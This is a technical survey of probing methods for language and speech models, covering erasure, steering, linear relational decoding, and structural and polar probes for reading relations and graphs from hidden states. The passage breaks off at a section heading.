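Ordinary probes of wav2vec 2.0, a speech model, identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. But removing acoustic or phonetic features from the encoding probe raised UV more than removing the speaker did, so a higher probe accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is more important to the model.

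A probe can decode a feature accurately even if the feature contributes little to the hidden state, because accuracy doesn't measure the size of a signal. Suppose a hidden state has two independent coordinates, one that is +10 or −10 depending on the entity and another that is +1 or −1 depending on the direction of a link. A probe can read both without error, but the entity accounts for about 99% of the variation and the direction for about 1%. The model may still use the direction, because a later layer can multiply that coordinate by a large weight.

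Shen and colleagues also tested whether probes for grammar succeed only because grammar correlates with word identity. They predicted hidden states in BERT and wav2vec 2.0 from grammatical features and context-free fastText word vectors. Removing the word vectors worsened the predictions more, but removing the grammatical features also increased the unexplained variance (UV). They conclude that the models encode some syntax beyond what the words explain.

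The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the fastText vectors may miss much of what a word's identity reveals, and that information would then be attributed to the grammatical features. A linear classifier recovered the part of speech from these vectors only 62.8% of the time, whereas Voita and Titov got 93.7% from ELMo's context-free vectors, although with different text and a larger probe. The grammatical features also include the word's position in the sentence, which BERT receives as part of its input.

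The size of a feature group also affects its contribution. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the vectors kept only about 57% of their contribution. The researchers therefore trust comparisons of the same feature across models more than rankings of different features.

### Properties the model does not need

A model can also encode a property that is useless for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then tested how well probes could tell past from present tense in new sentences, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. For one network design, which averages the states of a recurrent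 network, the probes scored 82.8% on the past-only network and 82.9% on the ordinary one.

Much of this information came from the word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the averaging network from random word vectors instead, the tense score dropped from 82.5% to 61.4%. This was still above chance, so the network had learned some information about tense during training. In synthetic tests, networks even encoded properties that were distributed as random noise.

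### Erasure

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it and see what happens to the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this for the final hidden states of BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the part of every hidden state that the probe reads. If w is a single direction of length 1, that means replacing h with

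h′ = h − (w · h)w.

They then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They passed the altered states to BERT's output layer to see how often it still produced the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Correct words after erasure | Correct words after random removal |
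|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly when nothing was removed. Erasing part-of-speech information did much more damage than removing random directions, so BERT's output seems to depend on it. Erasing information about where phrases start did no damage, even though a probe could identify phrase starts with accuracy well above the 59% achieved by always guessing the most common label. BERT might still use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. Across all six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasing the property.

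They also conclude that the type of grammatical link is important, but the table gives little support for this. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states, leaving only 30, and random removal was almost as harmful. In a second experiment, with the target words hidden from BERT, the procedure removed every dimension, so erasure and the random control gave the same result, 4.7%.

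Another control tests whether erasure removed more than the target property. Elazar and colleagues gave the property back as an explicit label and retrained the output layer. This restored accuracy to 97.3% for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical links, so erasing grammatical links had also removed other information. Even the 97.3% is somewhat inflated, because the extra training raises accuracy by 3 to 4 points without any erasure.

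### Steering

Steering changes a property instead of removing it, usually by adding a vector:

h′ = h + αv.

If v points from "Ana is the employer" to "Carl is the employer", adding enough of it should change a model's answer about who employs whom. Belinkov describes an early version of this approach by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a language model's hidden states. The changes had little effect on the model's general performance but improved its results on sentences designed to test agreement. The researchers concluded that probes can find features a model uses, though Elazar and colleagues found that they don't always do so.

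An intervention can change a model's answer even when the model doesn't use the information that the probe reads. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is +1 if Ana is the employer and −1 if Carl is, but it has no effect on the model's answer. The second is 0 for every ordinary sentence, and the model answers "Ana" only if it is above 1. A probe that adds the coordinates together identifies the employer perfectly. Steering along the same direction, by adding (2, 2), turns Carl's state (−1, 0) into (1, 2), and the answer changes from "Carl" to "Ana" because the second coordinate is now above 1. Ordinary questions would reveal the problem, because the model always answers "Carl" to them, unless another part of the network supplied the right answers.

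Erasure can also remove too little. If the direction of a link is stored in whether two signs match, a linear probe cannot detect it, so the procedure removes nothing, but the model's later layers can still compare the signs. A linear probe with accuracy no better than chance therefore doesn't show that the model cannot use the property, contrary to what Elazar and colleagues write.

These problems affect much of the research on the inner workings of neural networks. Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for claims in this field to be falsifiable and reproducible. For steering, that would mean predicting which answers should change and which should stay the same, then testing the prediction with vectors of equal length in random directions.

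### When a probe fails

A probe can have low accuracy even when the representation contains the property, either because the probe is too simple, as with the matching signs, or because the researchers chose the wrong token or layer. Early studies often read low accuracy as evidence that the property was absent. Belinkov quotes one from 2018: "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state".

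Probing studies may also have too little data. With 200 test sentences, a probe that identifies the employer 52% of the time has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so its true accuracy could be 50% or 58%. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much training data is needed to compare two probes. If a pilot study finds a gap of 10 points, the paper's formula gives about 40,000 training examples for vectors with 4,096 dimensions.

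The formula rests on a mathematical bound that uses 2³² × 4,097 as the number of possible probes. The correct number is (2³²)⁴⁰⁹⁷, because each of the 4,097 weights can take 2³² values, so the bound does not guarantee the result. The formula still did well as a rule of thumb in the paper's experiments, where the recommended amounts of data always gave more than an 80% chance of detecting a difference.

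A failed probe is more informative if the same probe, trained on the same amount of data, succeeds on other vectors. This comparison shows that the property is harder to extract from the first set, at least with that kind of probe. Different inputs with nearly the same vector, as in *DeepWalking Backwards*, are stronger evidence that information has been lost.

### Testing a claim about graph structure

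For a graph, the existence, direction and type of a link each need their own comparison, because each has a different shortcut:

| Claim | Possible shortcut | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The states show that two people are linked | Both people often appear in such links | False pairs made by recombining the people in true ones |
| They show who employs whom | The employer is usually named first | Active and passive sentences, with the roles swapped in half of them |
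| They show that the relation is "employs" | The two names suggest it | The same two names in sentences with other relations |
| The model uses the link | The change to the state also affects something else | Random changes of the same size, and questions whose answers should not change |

All four also require testing the probe on entities absent from its training data. The first three also require training the same probe on context-free vectors and on vectors from a model with random weights.

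A relation such as "parent of" is the best test of direction because the same person can fill either role. With "employs", a probe may succeed just by distinguishing companies from people.

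## Can relation types be read from the facts a language model has stored?

Most of the probes described so far were applied to sentences that state the relation. Facts learned in training are harder to probe because the text doesn't state them. When a language model processes only the name "Miles Davis", for example, any information about the trumpet has to come from the model's weights. Even if a decoder recovers "trumpet", it may not have recovered the relation "plays the instrument", because the experimenters often supply the relation themselves.

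### One map per relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a simple rule that leads from a subject (the head entity) to an object (the tail entity). Let s be the hidden state at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer. Let o be the final hidden state from which the model predicts the next word of "Miles Davis plays the". Many nonlinear layers lie between the two, and together they compute some function o = F(s). For a single relation, Hernandez and colleagues propose that an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) comes close to it:

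o ≈ βWs + b.

The model scores each possible next word by the dot product of o with that word's output vector. Apart from the constant, this score has the same bilinear form as RESCAL, which also has one matrix per relation.

They estimate W and b without training. Near any one subject s₀, a smooth function is approximately

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + (F(s₀) − Js₀).

J is the Jacobian, a table of how much each coordinate of o changes when each coordinate of s changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues use J to estimate W and the expression in brackets to estimate b. They compute both for eight subjects and average the results. The averaged Jacobian underestimates how much o changes, so they multiply it by β, which is 2.25 for the model GPT-J.

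The test drew on 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts and used only the facts that GPT-J got right. A map's faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which its top word matches the model's, exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. Each map comes from only eight examples, so it can hardly have memorised the answers for the other subjects. Simpler maps did worse, including one that only adds a constant vector, as TransE does.

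The maps can also change the model's answers. To make GPT-J answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, Hernandez and colleagues take the final state o′ for the guitarist Cat Stevens and add

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

to Miles Davis's hidden state. For almost all relations, such edits worked more often than the map's own predictions matched the model's. This is evidence that the model uses what the map reads, although steering can also change an answer by an unusual route.

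The maps can also recover facts that the model has stored but does not output. Prompts that included a falsehood twice, such as that England's capital is Oslo, reduced GPT-J's accuracy to 2%. A map applied to the last mention of the subject still produced the right answer 54% of the time.

### Relations without a good map

GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness on that relation. Most of the relations with the lowest faithfulness had people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest there may be too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly in one layer.

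A bad map may also result from the estimation method. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to match the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, and found linear structure that the Jacobian method missed. But they tested properties of sentences, such as tense and truthfulness, with only a few possible answers each, so their results don't settle the case of chief executives.

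Repetition in the training text explains part of the variation. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often the subjects and objects of 25 relations appeared together. These counts correlated at 0.82 with the success of edits like the one from trumpet to guitar. Edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, once a relation's pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times each for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. It made no difference when in training the pairs reached these counts.

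A map's success can be predicted without using the relation. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 7B neutral prompts such as "Australia is known for" and used Jacobians to read out the words that the entity's hidden state made most likely. They then checked how highly this list ranked the model's answer for each of 28 relations. The ranking correlated with the faithfulness of the relation's map at 0.74, and at 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models. Maps seem to work best for facts that the entity's name makes likely even when the prompt doesn't mention the relation. Faithfulness was 87.5% for a country's capital but 7.5% for a person's father, which the name usually doesn't make likely.

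Some of the good scores are also too high, because all these tests check only the first token of the answer. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to where they studied began with "University", and a map can match that token without identifying any particular university.

### A relation or a property?

When two relations share most of their answers, a map can return mostly correct objects without having kept the relation type. Suppose that eight out of ten people still live in the city where they were born. A map that returns each person's birthplace would then give the right city of residence 80% of the time. Only its errors on the two people who moved reveal that it has the wrong relation.

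Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, looked for overlaps between relations by applying the map for each relation to the subjects of every other. They extended the original dataset to 79 relations, many of which overlap in meaning. Three of them link an occupation, a university degree or a personal characteristic to the gender people associate with it. Each of these three maps worked on all three relations with about 65% accuracy, and the occupation map did better on characteristics than the characteristics map did. The maps for the colour of a fruit's inside and outside were also interchangeable, though both were right only about 30% of the time. Relations whose answers involve countries formed another group.

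Some overlaps were unrelated to meaning. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective. Christ and colleagues conclude that a map extracts a broad property, such as gender or country, rather than one specific relation.

This would help to explain why the maps take up so little space when stored together. In GPT-J, each matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, so the original 47 relations need about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues replaced the matrices with a small block of weights shared by all relations, much like TuckER's. If the block has sides of 50, 8 and 50, the total is

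4,096 × (50 + 8 + 50) + 50 × 8 × 50 ≈ 462,000 numbers.

Networks with fewer than a million parameters fitted the facts better than the Jacobian maps, which averaged 41%, but these networks were trained on the correct answers. On new subjects from the larger dataset, they averaged 42%, compared with 30% for always guessing a relation's most common answer. They produced working maps for new relations only when the training set included a nearly interchangeable relation.

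The gender maps are weak evidence that relation types are lost, because those relations differ mainly in their subjects. A subject such as an occupation or a university degree already shows which relation is meant. A stricter test uses relations that have the same subjects but different answers, such as Christ and colleagues' arithmetic relations, where "plus 6" takes 13 to 19 and "minus 3" takes it to 10. The shared network's maps for unseen arithmetic relations were right 96% of the time, so a linear map can be specific to one relation.

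Rohweder and colleagues ran a similar test on facts, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. They split the map for each relation into its subject term βWs and its constant b, then combined one relation's constant with the other's subject term. They did the same for an athlete's sport and position.

| Constant taken from | Subjects | Correct with its own subject term | Correct with the other relation's | Correct with the constant alone |
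|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The subject term for largest cities gives 12 largest cities when combined with its own constant and 12 capitals when combined with the other constant. In this small test, the constant determined which relation the map's output matched.

Invented scores for Australia show how this can work. Suppose the subject term gives Sydney 5 points, Canberra 4 and Ottawa 0. The constant for capitals adds 3 points to every capital, so Canberra scores highest with 7. The constant for largest cities instead adds 3 points to Sydney and Toronto, so Sydney scores highest with 8. The hidden state for "Australia" contributes both cities, while the relation comes from the constant. The researchers computed that constant from prompts with examples of the relation,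 so the relation type is partly in the decoder.

A constant can only favour a category of answers. If Ben is Ana's child and Dora is her mother, a bonus for mothers helps to pick out Dora only if Ben doesn't get the same bonus. The answers to "parent of" and "child of" come from the same set of people, so picking the right person depends more on the matrix.

### Recognising the relation

Researchers can also probe for the relation itself. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) had models fill in the blanks in Wikipedia sentences from which the two entities had been removed. They tested whether a linear probe could identify the relation just before the model wrote the object.

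They wanted to know which of the model's components suit such a probe best. An attention head is a component that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. The contribution of head h at position t is

Δₕ(t) = Oₕ Σⱼ aₕ(t, j) vₕ(j),

where vₕ(j) is the information the head takes from token j, aₕ(t, j) is the weight it gives to that token, and Oₕ is a matrix that converts the result for use in the rest of the model. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B and a choice of five relations, so guessing gives 20%.

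| What the probe receives | Five training examples per relation | One training example per relation |
|---|---|---|
| Each head's contribution separately | 91.1% | 42.8% |
| The full attention state | 86.8% | 58.9% |
| The full state in the MLP (the layer's other main part) | 85.9% | 38.4% |
| Each head's contribution from the subject's last token | 64.6% | 28.8% |

Popovič and Färber conclude that the heads' separate contributions are the best basis for relation classification, but this holds with five examples and not with one. Even the 91.1% is below the 97% or more that specialised relation classifiers achieve on the same dataset.

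The last row suggests that much of the information about the relation comes from tokens other than the subject. The rest of the sentence in the prompt often states the relation, for instance with the words "crosses the river". The test therefore shows that the relation can be read while the model recalls a fact, but the relation may come from the prompt rather than from the model's memory.

With 16 relations to choose from, the average F1 score fell to between 67% and 72%, depending on the model. The relations varied widely:

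| Relation | F1, Llama 3.1 8B | Different objects in Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| Constellation | 99.2% | 88 |
| Voice type | 90.7% | 96 |
| Sport | 76.1% | 2,170 |
| Child | 47.6% | 1,216,423 |
| Mother | 46.5% | 371,609 |
| Spouse | 40.7% | 826,642 |
| Part of | 39.8% | 576,931 |

Probes did worse on relations with many possible objects, and on those whose entities tend to have more than one link between them. A mother and child have two links on average, because Wikidata records the same family tie in both directions. A probe that detected a parent–child link but picked the parent at random would score about 50% on both relations. One that also confused these relations with marriage would score about 33%. The actual scores are between or close to these figures, but Popovič and Färber do not report which relations the probe mixed up.

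Typical words could also explain some of the differences, since relations with similarly worded sentences were easier to identify. When the probe chose the wrong relation, it relied strongly on words typical of that relation in only 5% to 8% of cases. It could still be using typical words as a shortcut, because they usually lead to the right answer.

The two kinds of test give very different results for constellations. Popovič and Färber's probe almost always recognises the relation between a star and its constellation, but according to Merullo and colleagues, Hernandez and colleagues' map found the right constellation for fewer than 30% of stars. Recognising that a sentence is about a constellation is much easier than working out which one from a star's name.

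### Many facts in one vector

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, offer a theory of how one vector could hold an entity's answers for many relations. In their setting, N subjects each have one answer for each of R relations, and the answers are random. They prove that a transformer with a single layer can store all N × R facts with vectors of

d = 6R log N + 1

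dimensions. Each subject's vector consists of R blocks, and each block contains a code for one answer. Miles Davis's vector might have "trumpet" in the block for instruments and "Alton" in the block for birthplaces. A code that distinguishes N answers needs only about log N coordinates, so doubling the number of subjects adds the same small number of dimensions each time.

The rest of the network only has to select the right block. Suppose the codes consist of zeros and ones, and q is 1 for the block of the relation in the question and 0 for all others. The network can then replace each coordinate a with

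max(0, a + q − 1),

which leaves the chosen block unchanged and sets the others to zero.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models on facts about 4,096 subjects to test whether they would learn a similar solution. For every relation, a linear map could read the answers from the subject vectors almost perfectly. The researchers then replaced all the facts with new random ones and rewrote the subject vectors to match. The rest of the network, left unchanged, got many of the new facts right, so it worked at least partly as a general selector. When they instead fixed the subject vectors at random values, a large enough model still memorised every fact, but it stored the facts entirely in its other weights, and linear maps from the subject vectors did no better than chance.

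Models with too few dimensions tended to lose the relation first. With 16 relations and 24 to 48 dimensions, 78% to 84% of wrong answers were correct for a different relation of the same subject. Random errors would fit this pattern only 0.37% of the time.

To test real language models, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each relation on the hidden states of five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. From a subject's hidden state, the probe had to predict the output vector of the first token of the answer. At the best layer, the average MRR over the five models was:

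- 0.69 for people
- 0.58 for companies
- 0.56 for buildings
- 0.55 for programming languages
- 0.44 for films

The best layer was usually between halfway and four-fifths of the way through the model. On T-REx, a separate collection of Wikidata facts, the probes ranked the right token first in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always choosing the most common answer. That test covered three of the models and only facts those models had stored.

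These scores don't come entirely from stored facts. For people, the MRR was already 0.44 at the input, where the probe gets only the vector for the last token of the name. That token is often part of a surname, which can suggest someone's native language or birthplace. Each probe also handles a single relation, so the researchers choose the type in advance. The results show that answers can be read from real models, but not that the models select them as the theory describes.

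### Memorised facts that the model cannot retrieve

All these maps and most of these probes assume that the model attaches facts to the entity's name. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, show that it may not. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and place of work, and wrote a six-sentence biography for each. A GPT-2 model trained on the biographies continued them with more than 99% accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained it to answer questions about half the people and tested it on the other half.

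| Biographies in training | Correct answers | Employer readable before any fact appears |
|---|---|---|
| One per person | 9.7% | about 2% |
| Five, reworded but in the same order | 41% | 5.5% |
| Five, with the same wording in shuffled order | 70% | 97.0% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% | 99.9% |

When trained on one biography per person, the model could reproduce the facts but rarely answer questions about them. Training a larger model for 1,350 passes through the biographies did not solve the problem.

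The last column comes from linear probes trained to predict the employer while the model read a biography. With one biography per person, they failed until the token just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned that a particular combination of birth date, university and other details leads to Meta, rather than that Anya Briar Forger works at Meta. Birth dates, which always came directly after the name, were the only facts the model could retrieve reasonably often (33%). When the biographies varied, the model could no longer rely on the preceding sentences, and the probes could read the facts from the name alone.

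Allen-Zhu and Li also gave the probes only a name, and the probes' accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions. A map that starts from the hidden state of a name would therefore miss most of the facts in the first row, even though the model's weights contain them.

A model can learn to answer questions about people with only one biography if its training data includes several biographies of other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and trained the model to answer questions about them. Its accuracy on people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Mixing questions into the original training also helped, and the model answered 86.6% of questions correctly for people whose questions it had not seen. A BERT-style model still failed on most facts that take several words to state.

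Later studies also distinguish storing a fact from retrieving it. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) finds that models trained identically on new facts can retrieve them differently, depending on which forms of question they were trained on beforehand. A little training on a form of question also helps a model retrieve facts it never saw in that form. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that the abilities to recall a fact and to recognise it emerge at different points in training.

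Retrieval can also fail temporarily. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a model learned two sets of biographical facts, then trained on new facts that overlapped with only one set. Its recall of the other set collapsed, then recovered as training on the new facts continued, although the model never saw the old facts again. A test during the collapse would have suggested that the model had lost facts that its weights still contained.

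## Can a graph described in a prompt be read from hidden states?

If a prompt contains the sentence "Carl employs Ana", the model does not have to retrieve the fact from its weights. The injectivity theorem makes it almost certain that the hidden states contain the whole prompt, including this triple. The triple may still be hard to read from the vectors for "Carl" and "Ana", and the model may not use it in that form. Researchers can invent a new graph for every prompt so that the model cannot rely on facts memorised in training. Their methods come from the study of grammar, because the grammatical structure of every sentence is a small graph.

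### The structural probe

In the grammatical tree of "The cat chases the mouse", "cat" and "mouse" both depend on "chases", and each "the" depends on its noun. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "cat" is one link from "chases" and two from "mouse". Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a matrix B that makes the hidden states match these distances:

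‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(i, j).

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states of two words, and d(i, j) is their distance in the tree. Training adjusts B to minimise the average absolute error over all pairs of words in a sentence. The same B is used for every sentence.

Any tree can fit exactly if the distances are squared. Suppose "chases" is at the origin and each link has its own perpendicular direction of length 1. "Cat" is then at (1, 0) and "mouse" at (0, 1), and by Pythagoras the squared distance between them is 2. Each further link in a path adds 1 to the squared distance.

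Hewitt and Manning rebuilt the tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. Words that are next to each other in a sentence are often not linked in the tree. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", an example from *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, "store" comes right before "was" but is four links away from it in the tree, while "chef" is one link away.

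| Source of the distances | True links recovered |
|---|---|
| Every word linked to the next | 48.9% |
| Untrained layer on ELMo's context-free vectors | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first trained layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The advantage over the untrained layer is much larger here than for parts of speech. B did as well with 64 to 128 output dimensions as it did at full size.

This decoder always returns a spanning tree, which has one fewer link than it has words, so it cannot return tens of thousands of false links, as the decoders in *RESTORE* did. A decoder for general graphs would not have this advantage, because a knowledge graph can have any number of links, including none.

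### Who chases whom

The structural probe can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat". In both sentences, each noun is one link from the verb and two links from the other noun, so even a perfect probe returns the same distances. A better method couldn't recover more from those distances either. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) notes that tables of tree distances correspond one to one with undirected trees, so the distances contain only the undirected tree.

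Hewitt and Manning proposed a second probe to find the direction of each link. It matches ‖Bh‖² to a word's depth, which is the number of links between the word and the top of the tree. If two words are linked, the deeper one depends on the other. For BERT-large, this probe identified the top word in 90.1% of sentences. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) combines the two probes to rebuild directed trees.

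Depth doesn't distinguish the two cat and mouse sentences, however, because both animals are one link below "chases", whichever does the chasing. The sentences differ in the type of each link, subject or object, which neither probe recovers.

### Adding an angle

The Polar Probe reads the type from the direction of the line between two vectors. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, trained one matrix B to minimise

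L_S + λL_A.

The first term, L_S, is the structural probe's error in the distances. The second, L_A, compares pairs of links. If s = hᵢ − hⱼ is the difference between two linked words and s′ is the difference for another linked pair, then

L_A = average of (cos(Bs, Bs′) − same(s, s′))²,

where "same" is 1 for links of the same type and 0 for links of different types. All subject links should therefore point one way, and all object links should point at right angles to them. The weight λ was 10.

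To decode a link, the probe picks the type whose average direction has the largest absolute cosine with Bs. The sign of that cosine then shows which word is the head. The line between "cat" and "chases" should point along the subject direction in one sentence and the object direction in the other.

The researchers measured this with the AUC, which is here the chance that two links of the same type are better aligned than two links of different types. Guessing gives 50%. The Polar Probe reached 95%, raw hidden states 80%, the structural probe 74%, and a Polar Probe on an untrained model 50%. Raw hidden states probably do well because nouns, verbs and articles lie in different regions, so the line from an article to a noun already differs in direction from the line from a noun to a verb. Subject and object links both join a noun to a verb, so telling them apart is a harder test than average.

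A stricter score counts a link only if its two words, direction and type are all correct. BERT-large scored 70.2%, Llama 2 7B 62.9% and Mistral 7B 60.6%.

### Five kinds of graph

Grammar is only a step towards a knowledge graph, whose links join people or objects instead of words. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, applied the method to five kinds of invented graph:

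| Graph | Example of a link |
|---|---|
| Order of variables | x is greater than z |
| Spatial layout | The ball is left of the plane |
| Social interaction | The pilot follows the teacher |
| Family tree | Amelia is the mother of James |
| Metro map | The mall is one stop after the lake on line A |

Each prompt listed every link in random order. The wording was also chosen at random from two equivalents, such as "James is the dad of Joseph" and "Joseph is the son of James", so the order of the names did not reveal the direction of the link. The prompt ended with a question that named all the entities in a fixed order, and the probe read the hidden states of those final names. The distance between two names in this list was unrelated to whether they were linked.

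For two entities, let δ = B(hᵢ − hⱼ). The probe also learns a direction p for each relation type r. The two parts of its loss are

L_s = average over graphs of 1 − ρ(predicted distances, true distances),

L_a = average over links and types of (cos(δ, p) − m)².

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the distances. The target m is 1 if relation r runs from i to j, −1 if it runs from j to i, and 0 if the link has another type. The weight on L_a was 5.

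The researchers trained a separate probe for each kind of graph on 30 graphs with 20 descriptions each, and tested it on 50 new graphs with 30 descriptions each. Performance peaked around layers 12 to 15 of Llama 3 8B. The rank correlation was about 0.80 for existence and between 0.50 and 0.70 for type. Both were close to zero in an untrained copy of the model. Scores rose during OLMo-7B's training and were higher in larger models of the Pythia family.

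### How to read the scores

These correlations are not percentages of links recovered. The study did not use a threshold to rebuild the graphs, so it doesn't show how many false links a reconstruction would contain.

The type score can also be well below 1 even when the geometry is perfect. Suppose the vectors for x, y and z lie evenly spaced on a line in order of size, and only neighbours count as linked. The line from x to z points in the "greater than" direction, but the correct value for that pair is 0 because x and z are not neighbours. If the score covers all ordered pairs, as its definition suggests, this arrangement scores only 0.82 with three variables and 0.63 with five. Type scores of 0.50 to 0.70 may therefore be closer to the maximum than they look.

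Both scores fell as the graphs gained entities. For social interactions and metro maps, adding two entities cut the type score by more than half. The measure itself causes some of the decline, but a perfect line loses only about a quarter of its score when the number of variables rises from three to five, so the hidden states probably also become harder to read.

When scored on existence, a probe could get every link right by detecting only which names appeared in the same sentence, because every sentence in the prompts that mentions two entities also links them. Adding sentences such as "The ball is not next to the plane" would distinguish such a probe from one that detects links. Type and direction are less vulnerable to this problem, because the two names alone don't show which entity is on the left.

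### New names and new wordings

Each kind of graph had only 13 entity names, so a probe could learn something about the names themselves. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore tested the probe with 13 new names and, separately, with new wordings of the relations, such as "leftward of" for "to the left of". New wordings lowered the scores modestly and new names lowered them much more, but the scores stayed well above the untrained baseline.

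The larger drop could occur even if the model represents links between new names just as clearly. The difference hᵢ − hⱼ contains both the relation between the two names and the difference between the names themselves. For 13 fixed name vectors, the differences between names lie in at most 12 dimensions, which B can learn to discard. New names differ along other directions, which B has not learned to discard. Training B on hundreds of names would show whether this explains the drop.

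The directions for different kinds of graph were also mostly unrelated, except that those for variable order overlapped with those for spatial layout. The results support a similar code in each domain, but not a shared set of directions that would let one probe read any graph.

### Why family trees and metro maps do not fit

In a flat space, two steps lead to the same place in either order. If "mother" is one step and "father" another, then a person's mother's father and father's mother end up at the same point, although they are different people. TransE has the same problem, because it also represents relations as steps. Relations that hold in both directions, such as "sibling of", are worse, because the step from one sister to the other would have to equal its own reverse. Diego-Simón and colleagues did not assign a direction to siblings.

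Metro maps fail because the journey between two stops can be much longer than the straight line between them. Suppose two lines cross at right angles and their stops are one unit apart. Two stops on different lines, each ten stops from the crossing, are 20 stops apart by train but only about 14 units apart in the plane. Two stops on the same line, nine stops either side of the crossing, are 18 apart by both measures, so the pair with the longer journey is closer together in the plane.

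The probe's type scores were unsurprisingly lowest for metro maps. Its type scores for family trees were fairly high even in the early layers, but the names probably helped, since "Isabel" suggests a mother or a daughter before the model has read anything about her family.

The small graph of Ana, Ben and Carl doesn't fit either. Each pair of people is one link apart, so their vectors should form a triangle with equal sides. But the two "parent of" links should point the same way, which would put the three people on a straight line. TransE avoids this conflict because its vector for "employs" can be twice as long as its vector for "parent of".

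### Does the model use the geometry?

Diego-Simón and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B questions about 500 graphs, such as "Which variable is immediately greater than y?" When the probe made larger errors in the types, the model tended to give the correct answer a lower score. Errors in existence were not correlated with the score. This would make sense if the distances partly reflect which names appeared together, which doesn't help answer the question.

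They also steered the model by converting a relation's direction p back into a vector v in the model's own space and adding or subtracting v at the correct answer's token. In the middle layers, adding v raised the probability of the correct answer and subtracting v lowered it, so the directions affect the output. But the experiment compared only adding and subtracting v, and did not test random vectors of the same length. The result is also not quite what we would expect from a map, because if z is just above y on a scale of size, pushing z further up should eventually make it too large to be "immediately greater than y". A stronger test would move one entity past another and check whether the model's answer changed to the new neighbour.

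### Neighbouring words and deep structures

These probes fail on some sentences, which average scores on ordinary text don't reveal. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested the structural and polar probes on natural sentences and 80,000 artificial ones. Both probes were more accurate on links between neighbouring words. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy on the link between them by about 40 percentage points. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly with distance than the structural probe's.

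The probes also made errors when a noun other than the subject was next to the verb. In "The mouse by the cat moves", they could attach "cat" rather than "mouse" to "moves". Similarly, in "The neighbour of Ana employs Ben", a probe might identify Ana as Ben's employer.

Depth was a problem too. For links ten levels down in a tree, the trained probes were no more accurate than distances between raw hidden states. The predictability of the words made little difference.

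These results mean that a good average can come largely from short, shallow links. The hidden states may still contain the missing links, since a model may store long-range links in a form that a single distance cannot express.

### One score per relation

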